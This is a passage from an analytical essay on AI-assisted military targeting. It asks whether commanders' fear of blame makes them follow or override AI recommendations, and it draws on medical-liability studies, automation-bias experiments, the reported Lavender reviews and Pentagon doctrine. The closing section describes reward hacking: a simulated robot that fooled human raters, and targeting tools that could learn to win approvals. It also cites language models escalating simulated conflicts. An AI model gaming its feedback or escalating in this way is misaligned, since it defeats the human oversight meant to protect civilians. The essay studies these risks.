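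The department's announcement of the first version, reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gave lawyers about 10 days to finish a review once they had the necessary information. The reported corrections do not affect that deadline, so it presumably still applies. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If the official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

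Some of this is sensible. Two bases that buy the same jammer hardly need separate safety reviews, and the deaths at Port Shuaiba show that a missing defence can get soldiers killed. Shooting at drones is also less likely to kill civilians than choosing buildings to strike, although the Patriot air-defence system has killed people in aircraft it misidentified. The memo does not change the rules on using these weapons in operations.

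But a reviewer who cares about his career has a reason to approve. If he refuses, he has to sign his reasons and have his decision recorded as a risk, while the announcement requires no similar explanation if he approves. A commander has a similar incentive if his superiors punish delay. The Pentagon could extend this approach to review to other autonomous weapons as it builds a new command for them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027.

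### Does approval make commanders less careful?

Approval can make a commander careless if he takes it as proof that someone else has checked the target, much as some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to catch stale intelligence before the Minab strike. A long list of approvals makes that assumption easier and gives an officer someone else to blame afterwards.

The case for approval is that a colonel cannot test a weapon thousands of times himself. Without outside testing, he would have to refuse useful weapons or rely on the contractor's claims. Reviewers have also turned weapons down. In the 1990s the Pentagon began developing LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack them on its own. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, officials never fielded it because the risk of attacking the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search.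 A commander who knows that reviewers sometimes refuse has more reason to trust a weapon they approve. The counter-drone memo weakens that reason by discouraging reviewers from refusing.

Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the reviews are. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the 3000.09 process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In the survey reported by KJZZ, four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of those projects were in early stages, so this doesn't prove that unsafe weapons are reaching troops. But the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

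A certificate is most likely to make a commander careful if it explains where testers used the weapon, how often it failed and what it tends to mistake for a target. He could then focus his staff's checks where the weapon is weakest. But the same details would count against him if he ignored them, so a commander who cared only about protecting himself might prefer a certificate that just said "approved".

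## Is it safer for a commander to follow an AI recommendation than to override it?

A commander who rejects a targeting tool's recommendation usually leaves a record that investigators can find if people die. In medical experiments, mock jurors judge doctors more harshly for wrongly rejecting a machine's advice than for wrongly following it. Commanders may feel the same pressure to follow the tool, but the effect depends on whether it recommended a strike or warned against one.

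The colonel could override his tool in either direction. Suppose it scores a house at 97, but he sees children's clothes on a washing line in the video and refuses to strike. That night a rocket crew fires from the house and kills twelve of his soldiers. Or suppose the tool scores a house at 12, but an informant says an enemy commander is inside, and the colonel strikes and kills a family. Investigators would ask whether he had read the video sensibly or had good reason to trust the informant, as they would have if there had been no tool. They would also ask why he trusted his own judgment over a score that turned out to be right.

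An AI tool's score is easier to hold against a commander than advice from his staff. A human adviser may have hedged, or may remember the conversation in his own favor, while the tool's log shows the score and the time. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on stress in the profession, notes that some institutions already keep a similar record by storing AI findings permanently with the patient's images.

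### A model of the choice

An illustrative model, similar to the earlier one for firing or holding fire, shows how the record could change a self-protecting commander's decision. Let q be his estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let F be how much a failure would hurt him personally if he had followed the recommendation, and O how much it would hurt him if he had overridden it. The model assumes that exactly one of his two options will turn out well.

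If he follows the recommendation, he pays F whenever it is wrong, so his expected cost is qF. If he overrides it, he pays O whenever it was right, so his expected cost is (1 − q)O. Following is cheaper for him when qF is less than (1 − q)O, which rearranges to:

q < O / (F + O)

Suppose a commander faces a penalty F for following a wrong recommendation and a penalty O for overriding a right one. If the penalties are equal, he follows any recommendation he thinks is more likely right than wrong. If O is three times F, he overrides only when he thinks the recommendation is more than 75 percent likely to be wrong. A colonel who thinks a recommendation is 60 percent likely to be wrong will therefore follow it, because following has an expected penalty of 0.6F and overriding has one of 1.2F. If F is three times O, the threshold falls to 25 percent, and he will override some advice that he thinks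 is probably right.

The model includes only the consequences for the commander. If killing a family is far worse than missing a rocket crew, he should reject a recommended strike even when it is much more likely to be right than wrong, but the penalties he faces may give him reason to approve it. F and O also depend on whether anyone discovers the mistake. Because superiors notice a missed rocket crew more readily than a dead family, O can exceed F even in an army that severely punishes every wrongful strike it discovers.

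### Can the law require him to follow the machine?

International humanitarian law doesn't oblige a commander to attack any particular target, so he doesn't break it by rejecting a recommended strike, though he may be disobeying an order or disappointing his general. Ignoring a warning is legally riskier because of the duty to take feasible precautions. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, that duty applies to choosing weapons and methods as well as checking targets, and the United States accepts a similar duty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances.

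A lawyer could argue that this duty sometimes requires a commander to consult a tool and take its warnings seriously. Suppose the tool is already running in the colonel's headquarters, gives a score within a minute, and has detected families that his staff missed in similar streets. A colonel who strikes without checking the score has then arguably not done everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers have had a similar debate about precision-guided bombs. The usual view is that armies need not always use them, but a commander who has one available in a crowded city may struggle to justify dropping an unguided one. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI recommendation.

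Even on that argument, the colonel would have to consider the warning but could still reject it. He may have video from five minutes ago that the tool has not processed. He also needs to know which mistakes the tool makes, not just how often it is right. In an invented example, 50 of 100 houses hold fighters and 50 hold families. The tool correctly marks all the fighters' houses but wrongly marks eight families' houses as holding fighters, so it is 92 percent accurate. The colonel's staff miss 15 of the fighters' houses and wrongly mark two families' houses, so they are 83 percent accurate. The tool is more accurate overall, but relying on it would endanger four times as many families.

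The same duty can require the colonel to reject a recommendation. If his staff could check a house that scored 97, the score does not excuse striking it without that check. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on an unverified report. He also argues that a commander cannot ethically or legally use a system that he can't reliably understand in the circumstances, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be better. As with criminal liability, though, it may be enough for the commander to know how often the tool errs in such streets, and in which direction.

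He could satisfy both demands by striking only when the tool and the staff agree. In the example, if their mistakes were unrelated, this would put fewer than one family at risk on average, but he would still miss 15 houses with fighters and lose time. The mistakes will be unrelated only if his staff reach their own view before they see the tool's score.

### What mock jurors decide about doctors

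Researchers have tested the choice between following and overriding AI advice most directly in medicine. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. American law favours standard care, so on this reasoning a doctor who wants to avoid liability should provide standard care regardless of what the AI recommends.

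Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested that prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an AI system that recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

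Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to juries.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
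|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

All three groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, which is unsurprising because he went against both the machine and normal practice. The doctor who rejected the unusual dose and gave standard care was rated no better than the one who accepted the unusual dose, although the reasoning of Price and colleagues implies he should have been the safest. The Americans in 2020 rated him slightly lower, and in the later study the difference was too small to matter in any group.

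The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points among Americans in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also worded the question slightly differently.

Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so they can't show whether having AI made the consequences of a mistake worse for the doctor. Michael Bernstein and colleagues did include that comparison, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two cases, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about a radiologist who missed a chest abnormality.

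In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. Compared with working alone, agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist a little, and contradicting it hurt him much more.

If a commander's risks followed the same proportions, F would be about 50 and O about 75. His threshold for overriding the AI would be 60 percent, so he would follow some advice he thought was probably wrong.

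When Bernstein's team told jurors how often the AI wrongly gives the all-clear, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the case where the radiologist had agreed with the AI and both had missed the bleed. Bernstein says that people who know the AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. Publishing error rates therefore lowers both F and O, and makes overriding relatively safer only if O falls by a larger proportion.

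The other change was to let the radiologist form his own view before seeing the AI's. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Nearly 75 percent found that he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. Only 53 percent did if he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. With F still at 50, this would lower the threshold to about 51 percent, almost neutral. But the radiologist who read the scan twice had also done more work, so jurors may have been rewarding effort more than independence. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

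### Where the comparison with command fails

The radiology cases resemble only one of the colonel's two overrides. When he strikes a house that scored 12, he dismisses the software's indication that the strike is a mistake, and someone dies. Jurors who blamed the radiologist would probably blame him too. When he refuses to strike a house that scored 97, an enemy rocket crew causes the later deaths, and we can learn little from the medical studies about how people would judge him.

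Wrongly following the machine also has different consequences. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm sends a healthy patient for more tests, which cost money and cause anxiety, whereas a colonel who accepts a mistaken recommendation to strike can kill a family. This should make F larger for the colonel, but only if someone discovers the mistake, which is less likely than in a hospital, where relatives can see the harm and sue.

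Commanders also lack the established standards that doctors can point to, such as a standard dose, because armies have not had AI targeting tools long enough to settle when a reasonable officer would trust one. Common practice may settle the question. Tobia and colleagues expect any legal incentive to accept AI advice to strengthen as its use becomes common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. For example, if every other brigade accepts recommendations scored above 95, a colonel who doesn't would have to explain why.

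A commander's judges are mostly his superiors, not jurors. The German doctors are the nearest parallel, since they were professionals judging a colleague. They were more lenient overall than either group of laypeople but still thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. Unlike the doctors, a general may have ordered the colonel to use the tool, and that order looks wise if the colonel ignored a correct recommendation.

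The military record doesn't clearly show that overriding is riskier for the commander. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 followed a wrong classification, and no one is publicly known to have been punished. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as the opposite case, in which the crew rejected correct output from its combat system. Its captain kept his command, but the crew had misread the data and didn't knowingly overrule it. A colonel who types "rejected" beside a correct warning has a weaker excuse than the Vincennes captain did.

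### Fear or trust?

A commander who approves a bad recommendation may believe it, or he may be protecting himself. In the model, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads the officer to underestimate q. Self-protection doesn't change his estimate of q but raises the threshold, so he goes along with advice he privately doubts. An investigator who sees only that he pressed "approve" cannot tell which happened.

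Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that participants with no career at stake deferred strongly to AI recommendations. They ran one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

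The instructions reminded participants that errors could kill children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed, they still reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. They reversed their decisions on whether to kill at similar rates. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

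Participants who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more, and those in the online experiment rated it better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants changed their minds at least partly because they trusted the robot's competence. Those who gave in had also been less sure of their first answer, with about 50 percent confidence compared with about 66 percent for those who held firm. It is reasonable to take a second opinion when one is that unsure, but they gave too much weight to an adviser whose accuracy they had no evidence for.

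People are harder to mislead when they can check the advice. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets had seconds to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, but on the easier trials they could compare the wings and tail with a guide. When the AI's advice on those trials was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time, by the study's statistical model, compared with 18 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. They switched nearly twice as often when they had read that their adviser was extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

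Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 trials, roughly the number of easy trials in which cadets received any AI advice. Those trials therefore seem to include many in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to reject.

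An earlier version of the experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more willing to defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. After advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of the technology had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures combine responses to good and bad advice, so a higher rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes.

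People also defer to human advisers, and they defer on moral questions as well as factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. Thirty changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed again. Some might have changed their answers without any advice, since the study had no group that answered the question repeatedly without an adviser.

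None of these experiments gave participants personal consequences for overriding the machine, so they show that automation bias can produce deference by itself but not how much self-protection adds. The evidence for self-protection comes mainly from medicine. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the AI's. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." But doctors who worry about liability don't necessarily change their diagnoses because of it.

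A researcher could separate the two motives by asking officers for a confidential estimate of q before they decide, and telling only half of them that superiors will see the log. If officers in that half approved recommendations they had rated as probably wrong more often than the other officers did, they would be protecting themselves. The answer matters because training can correct an officer's estimate of a tool's reliability but can't protect him if he overrides the tool and is wrong.

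### Does an audit trail make him more careful?

An audit trail records what a system's users saw and did. Filler argues that such records can strengthen accountability because they preserve the information a commander had and the options he rejected. He distinguishes traceability, which is evidence of how a decision was made, from accountability, which means that a person has to answer for it. A log gives investigators what they need to hold a commander to account and doesn't absolve him of responsibility.

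Detailed logging is a good reply to the fear that AI will leave nobody answerable, and it applies to following the AI as well as overriding it. If the log shows that the duty officer approved a strike after two seconds without opening the video, following the tool no longer looks like a safe choice. But if the log contains only the score and the decision, blind approval looks the same as careful approval, while every override stands out.

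Armed forces could ask for the same short explanation whether an officer accepts or rejects a recommendation, so that the record doesn't favour approval. Under the Pentagon's 2026 counter-drone memo, by contrast, officials who review equipment have to sign their reasons only when they refuse a request. Asking for an explanation either way would slow every decision a little, and officers who handle hundreds of targets would soon start pasting in stock phrases.

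Officers could also record their own judgement before the tool shows its score. The radiology follow-up suggests that this would protect officers who later disagree with the machine. It might not make them disagree more often, because participants in the missile experiments also answered first and still abandoned their answers most of the time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further by requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears, or by showing the advice only on request.

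Investigators usually open the decision log only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a colonel overrides 40 recommendations in a year and is right 32 times. Investigators looking into one of the other eight would see that he rejected correct advice, but not that he stopped 32 bad recommendations. Armies could review a random sample of decisions, including those that ended well, and give the officer's whole record to anyone who judges a single failure. The sample would have to be small, because establishing who was in a house would often require sending someone to look or watching it for days.

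The most direct remedy would be a rule that protects an officer from adverse action over an override if he recorded a specific reason at the time and the reason was sensible given the information he had. The rule should require less for refusing a recommended strike than for striking despite a warning about civilians. One officer's doubt could be enough to refuse, while striking could require a second officer to agree. The protection would also have to cover relief from command and promotion. Generals would resist that, since they can now remove a commander for "loss of confidence" without mentioning the override.

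## Do commanders keep the decision, or only the approval?

A rule that protects sensible overrides does little for an officer who has no time to form his own view. He can fear blame and insist on approving every strike himself, yet still approve targets without examining them or judging whether they should be struck.

Witnesses raised this problem in September 2026 at the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot write laws. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

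The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison judged well in seconds because he could see the man's face and had the authority to stop his squad. A duty officer who sees only a score of 97 might judge no better even with an hour to decide.

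Nominal approval is bad for the officer who gives it, because he can be blamed for a decision he hardly made. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A colonel who thought only of his career would want either a real chance to judge or not to sign at all, and might pass the approvals to his duty officer. His superiors have more reason to want him to sign, since his signature lets them say that a human decided.

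### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of very short reviews concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described it in April 2024. Their report relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. Fortune (2024) reported that the system listed up to 37,000 people and that the army knew it was right only about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. It is unknown how many of them the army attacked.

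One source said that staff normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. A reviewer could therefore notice if the system had mistaken a woman for a militant, but not if it had picked the wrong man.

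The IDF denies this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. According to the AI Incident Database, the army had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" in November 2023. That does not directly contradict the denial, because the earlier statement was about a different system, the Gospel.

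Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The sources are anonymous, and all of them spoke to the same journalist. The army replied by describing what its directives require, but did not say how long analysts actually spent. Both accounts could be partly true if the army had a sound rule but its staff were too busy to follow it. The Conversation also quotes an Israeli intelligence source who called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

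### How many targets can one officer check?

CENTCOM's former commander said its system could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in a day and worked for twelve hours without a break, he would have about 43 seconds for each.

| Time per target | Targets one officer can review in 12 hours | Officers needed for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
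| 5 seconds | 8,640 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 2,160 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 360 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 72 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 84 |

At 20 seconds each, he would finish in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, which might be enough to watch some recent drone video and check a map, the headquarters would need 14 officers doing nothing else. One officer could get through the 37,000 names reportedly on Lavender's list in 17 twelve-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, but would need 514 shifts at ten minutes each.

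The table somewhat overstates the problem, because other people have usually examined a target before the final approver sees it. If all twenty members of a targeting cell shared the review, they would have more than 14 minutes per target. But they also have other work, and if each of them assumes that a colleague or the software has done the checking, the extra people add little. The hypothetical colonel's headquarters has much less time, because forty names arrive each minute and only two officers are on shift, so each officer has three seconds per name.

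In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time helps less and less after about seven.

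Those figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Taking in the traffic around a car is much easier than working out who is inside a house, so seven seconds is unlikely to be enough for a targeting list. The reported Lavender review was four times as long as the five-second minimum. ARI accepts that time alone does not guarantee real oversight, and that operators also need training and a display showing the basis for a recommendation.

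An extra human step can also fail, as it did in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. According to ARI, after the first shootdown killed the crew of a British Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human action. Near Karbala, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without knowing or remembering that this would make the system fire.

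Three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026. The bill calls for human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. It would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, instead of requiring a minimum review time, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

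Checking a second source is a better safeguard than a few more seconds of review, but the source has to be recent and independent. Human analysts compiled the database that listed the school in Minab as a military site, so an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it would not have caught the mistake. Fresh drone video would have been more useful, but watching it takes minutes, and a headquarters with a thousand targets a day would have to add staff or strike less often.

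### Who decides how much to delegate?

Most of these limits are outside the commander's control. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, argues that the human in the loop risks being "ornamental". She also argues that attention to the last step distracts from earlier human choices about a system's design and data. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she points out that those choices already shape what the final approver can see and do. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point about rules at the September hearing, saying that if commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that decision.

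In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. According to Bloomberg News, which obtained the text and whose report NDTV reprinted as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new version describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

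If the colonel moved from approving each strike to monitoring them, strikes would no longer wait when he fell behind. They would go ahead unless he intervened. The doctrine holds him responsible under both arrangements. An officer who fears blame can protect himself by being slow to approve strikes, though his superiors may replace him for it. If he only monitors them, he has to spot an error and intervene before the weapon strikes.

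The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon, which would still need review under Directive 3000.09 unless exempt. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI in targeting, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but the doctrine tells planners and weapon buyers what to prepare for.

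Pete Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command could have a larger effect, because it concerns money and people. He announced it on 30 September 2026 as a new headquarters to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. According to the National Law Review, the small Pentagon office preparing the command will recommend how the services divide their investment and shape their manpower, while the services keep most of the purchasing money. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

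The command does not exist yet. The president can create it under current law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander. The Army isn't waiting for the command, and its guidance of 1 October calls for autonomous units across branches from armour to engineers, and for faster fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning systems that shoot, by the 2028 fiscal year.

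The most important decisions about delegation may already have been made by the time the colonel takes over a brigade organised this way. He can order his staff to check every target by hand only if he still has a staff large enough to do it. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth's plan promises to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. That may give the colonel more influence over equipment, which would help him choose between two targeting tools but probably wouldn't let him reject both.

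Congress could settle the question but has not. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which supports new limits, argues that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

Some advocates of autonomous weapons think that approving each strike is the wrong test of a commander's control. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that commanders can exercise judgement in advance by setting limits on what a weapon can do, and asks which missions really need approval in real time. It warns that restraint could leave American forces slower and more vulnerable if their enemies do not show the same restraint.

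The colonel can spend a whole day deciding where, when and against what kind of target a munition may act, but only seconds on each name in a fast-moving list. His responsibility would also be easier to establish, because he would have chosen the limits himself. But limits set in advance protect civilians only while conditions stay roughly as he expected, and in a city a family can move into a house overnight. He would also need the authority to set narrow limits, and his division might want wide ones.

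### Israel, China and Russia

Whether fear of punishment encourages human control also depends on who punishes officers and for what. In Israel, the army's chief can dismiss an officer within days, as he did after the World Central Kitchen strikes. Military prosecutors decide on criminal charges and seldom bring them. The International Criminal Court is a more realistic threat to Israeli officers than to most American officers, because it claims jurisdiction over Gaza through Palestine's membership. In 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and his former defence minister.

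Israeli officers nevertheless seem to have had wide permission to use automated lists. According to +972, the army approved their use of Lavender's lists early in the war. According to a report carried by the NZ Herald and based on more than a dozen interviews, the army also accepted many more civilian deaths than in the past. Some interviewees thought automation had made this possible by producing so many low-level targets. If they are right, an officer who approved a doubtful name had less reason to fear his superiors, because they had loosened the limits he worked within.

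There is very little public evidence about how Chinese and Russian officers weigh blame when they use AI, so any comparison has to start from how their governments treat officers in general. The Chinese armed forces belong to the Communist Party. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and party committees make the major decisions. The party's investigators punish officers mainly for corruption and disloyalty. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is hardly any modern record of how it treats officers after mistaken strikes.

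China's leaders have also complained openly about their officers' judgement. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who studies the Chinese military, has collected official criticism of commanders who cannot assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. These concerns might lead the leadership to welcome a machine that decides for their officers, but they might equally distrust one that acts without the party's approval. Nothing in the public record shows which concern is stronger.

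In Russia, speaking out has been more dangerous for an officer than being accused of killing civilians. Vladimir Putin gave the 64th Motor Rifle Brigade an honorary title in April 2022, weeks after Ukraine accused it of atrocities in Bucha. Major General Ivan Popov lost command of the 58th Army in 2023 after complaining about heavy losses and poor support, and a court later sentenced him to prison for fraud, which he denied. A Russian colonel who learned from these cases would be more afraid of being punished for reporting that a new weapon works badly than for the civilians it kills.

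These few prominent cases do not show how an ordinary brigade commander in either country behaves. They do suggest that personal accountability restrains commanders only where superiors or courts care about wrongful deaths. An American policy that relies on officers' self-interest therefore could not assume that an opponent's officers have the same incentive.

### Which machine errors would a self-interested commander catch?

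Approval is supposed to protect people from an unreliable machine, but modern AI can be unreliable in ways that are hard for an approver to notice. A machine-learning system can become much less accurate in unfamiliar conditions and still give confident answers. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition had been trained on Middle Eastern and Afghan data, and it was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until its developers added suitable images. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that a small change in the input can produce a very different output.

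A human approver is most useful when an error is obvious. Just Security notes that opacity makes it hard for operators to recognise unreliable results, particularly as speed and scale increase. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* therefore calls the human in the loop a false source of security. Both are right that a person's presence isn't enough, but an approver will still catch some errors. A commander who fears for his career will look hardest for the errors that could end it.

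| Error | Can he see it in time? | Is he likely to be blamed? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target next to his own troops | Yes, if his map is current | Yes | He stops the strike |
| A known hospital or aid office | Yes, if the no-strike list is current | Yes | He stops the strike |
| A family in a house with a high score | Only with more time or video | Seldom | He approves the strike |
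| An old military site that is now a school | Only with recent images | Only if it becomes a scandal | He probably approves the strike |
| An enemy position missing from the list | No, since the tool never shows it | Yes, if his soldiers die | He asks for a longer list |
| A slight excess of targets every day | No, since each one looks normal | Hardly ever | He approves the strikes |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the day's 1,000 targets are wrong. The officer spends ten minutes on each of the 60 targets near hospitals, embassies, aid offices or friendly troops. That leaves him two hours for the other 940, or less than eight seconds each. If six of the 60 are wrong, he catches five of them, but he catches none of the 94 errors among the rest. His review prevents only 5 percent of the wrongful strikes, even though it removes most of the danger to his career.

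Approval is an even weaker protection against a misaligned system, one that pursues an aim its users did not intend. Ordinary training can produce such a system, because developers often train it to score well on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a harmless example. Researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

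A targeting tool could develop a similar fault if its developers used officers' approvals to train it. If officers checked only that each target was male, the tool would get the same positive feedback for a civilian man as for a fighter. If they rejected mistakes near hospitals but approved mistakes in private houses, training would reduce only the mistakes near hospitals. The approval rate would rise, and people might conclude that the tool was improving. Nobody has shown that this happened with Lavender or Maven, but it follows from training on approvals that do not measure whether the targets were correct.

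An unintended aim may also be impossible to see in any single recommendation. A tool that favoured a larger attack might list 1,030 buildings on a day when it should have listed 1,000, and each of the extra 30 could look as plausible as the rest. The risk is greater when commanders ask AI for plans as well as targets. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, warns of growing evidence that leading language models behave dangerously in simulated crises. In one such study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues found that five models, all now outdated, tended to escalate simulated conflicts. A colonel could approve every step of an escalation because each was a reasonable response to the one before, and his superiors would be unlikely to blame him for the overall result.

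A commander's self-interest is a better safeguard when a system's failures are obvious. He would quickly withdraw a weapon that attacked his own soldiers, left its assigned area or failed to return when ordered, because he could not hide the failure or easily explain why he had kept using the weapon.

To detect the less visible faults, someone would have to examine many decisions together. Feldstein urged the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted strikes hit their intended targets, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wanted the Pentagon's annual civilian-casualty reports to state whether AI was involved. A review of this kind might uncover wrongful strikes that nobody had noticed, so a colonel who worries about his career has little reason to request one for his own brigade, and his superiors would have to order it.
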